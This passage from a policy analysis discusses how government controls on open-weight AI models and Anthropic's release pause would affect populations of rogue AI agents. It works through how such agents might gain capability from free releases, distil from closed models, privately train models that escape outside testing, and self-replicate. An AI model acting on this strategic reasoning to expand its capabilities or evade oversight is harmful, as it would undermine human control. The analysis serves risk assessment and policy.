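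By mid-October the United States still had no general ban, according to Zhou. Congress was considering narrower rules that would not take any model off the internet. The proposed China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them, and a section of the Senate's defence bill would impose similar limits on the Defense Department.

A separate Senate bill could go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block the release of advanced models it judged unsafe, although companies could challenge its decisions in court. As of September, the negotiators hadn't published a text. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies with such models, but they mostly keep their best models closed already. The bill could prevent an American company from publishing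 a future frontier model, but it wouldn't apply to the most likely source of the next record-setting open model.

The government can act quickly against a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nobody could have switched K3 off for everyone. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

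*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that an earlier American export rule for model weights excluded weights that developers had already published, so it did not affect most open-source development. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. Removing old models from the reach of rogue AIs looks close to impossible, but preventing new releases needs the cooperation of only a few dozen companies and the governments that oversee them.

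### What China has done

China's decisions matter more and are harder to predict. In July its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. CNAS (2026) says the options included barring public release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a compromise in which developers would freely publish basic models, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

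China's draft export controls of October 16 partly fit that description. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which works from the Chinese documents, reports that a model would need an export licence if its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten on major public evaluations at the time of export. The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on what China calls its "core data".

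K3 probably took less than a fifth of that much compute, but its 2.8 trillion parameters put it well over the size limit. Timewell reports that Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model has about 2.4 trillion, which is also over the limit. The controls don't cover technology that is already public, so K3 would stay available. New open releases aren't exempt, but the ministry lists them among the exports that can get a licence automatically.

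The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). If officials applied those rules strictly to general models, they could hold back the abilities most useful to rogue agents, but a good programming model has many of the same abilities.

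CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* reads the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open models. The short-term evidence suggests otherwise. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to a social media account linked to state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Registration isn't a licence, but on November 4, nineteen days after the draft came out, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is over the proposed size limit.

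The public comment period closed on November 15. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives no date for the final rules, and Token Runner found no final version when it checked in late October. DeepSeek's new review policy, published on December 3, suggests that companies are preparing to be more selective about what they release.

China also has reasons to keep releasing open weights. Cheung and Wang see the releases as a response to its shortage of computing power, since other people can run the models on their own chips, and as a way to give Chinese chipmakers models to design for. Neither reason will disappear soon. A complete stop therefore looks unlikely in the next year, but delays to a few of the strongest models look quite likely. A serious incident involving a downloaded model could quickly change this outlook.

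### Whether Anthropic's pause slows open developers

Open releases could also slow down because their developers have less to copy. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Developers who distil from Anthropic's models would have to wait for a better one.

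The effect would take time to appear. Claude Fable 5.2 came out before the pause and is still ahead of K3.1 Pro, so open developers can keep learning from it. If they need about 8.6 months to match a new frontier model, as scaling01 estimated for Mythos Preview, they won't catch up with Fable 5.2 before the summer of 2027. Anthropic may have ended the pause by then, and even if it hasn't, open developers could use models from OpenAI or Google.

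Anthropic's efforts to prevent distillation may matter sooner. Zhou reports that in October the company introduced new safeguards, which it said had cut the reasoning text others could extract by 90 to 99%. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic acknowledged that distillers could move to less protected services, and called on other companies to adopt similar defences. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November on remote access to American AI technology. The rule could make distillation harder still if it limits Chinese developers' use of closed models.

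This matters only to the extent that open developers depend on distillation, which is disputed. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's models. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the companies behind the open-weights letter denied that Kimi was built on stolen material and said that every major lab uses distillation. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only weeks after the new safeguards, too soon for them to have had much effect on it.

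A slowdown in open releases would help a population of rogue AIs less than a complete stop. The population catches up only if its effective compute grows faster than that of the best open models. Suppose its effective compute grows threefold a year through better methods alone, while growth for the best open models slows to twofold. The population would gain on them by a factor of 1.5 a year and take about 6.1 years to close a twelvefold gap, compared with 2.3 years if releases stopped.

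The population would also lose its teacher models. If it wanted to distil from closed models to train K3.1 Pro further, it would face the same safeguards as a Chinese company, probably with fewer accounts and less money.

### Whether a stop would make rogue agents less dangerous

Between January and November 2026, the best open model's ECI score rose from 148 to somewhere between 156 and 166. If releases had stopped in January, a population of rogue AIs would have had to make up those points through its own training. Small populations would lose the most, because they now get the same free models as large ones but couldn't afford the chips or the failed attempts involved in training their own.

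However, a stop would give rogue agents their first good reason to invest in training. An improvement to K3.1 Pro that might now be obsolete in six months could stay useful for years, so the agents could justify spending much more on it. They would also no longer need to pass their goals to each new download, because they could keep improving the same model.

If rogue AIs trained their own models, outsiders would know less about those models. When Moonshot publishes a model, AISI and others can download it, test what it can do and prepare for it. They couldn't do that with a model rogue AIs had trained in private. But training takes a lot of chips in one place, and investigators might find those more easily than they would notice a download.

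Based on the numbers above, the loss of free upgrades seems to outweigh the new incentive to train for several years. While releases continue, a population can expect to gain roughly the frontier's 14 points a year for free, a few months late. If releases stopped, it might gain seven to ten points from further training, then have to wait until it could afford a much larger run. The incentive could outweigh the loss for a population with tens of millions of dollars, especially if researchers kept publishing their methods. This would happen sooner if the agents were better at research than TasteVal suggests.

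The value of stopping releases also depends on how good the last release is. GLM-5.2 could already replicate itself in Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests, and K3.1 Pro is stronger. If a downloaded model is good enough for agents to survive on their own, stopping now would limit how capable those agents became but wouldn't prevent them from getting started.

Agents deciding whether to train would have to guess how long the stop would last. Companies would keep training models in private, and a government that had restricted their release could lift the restriction. If releases resumed after two years and private models had kept improving at the recent pace, the first new release could be nearly 30 points better than the last one before the stop. A population that had spent those two years training a model to match K3 would then do best to replace it with the new one.
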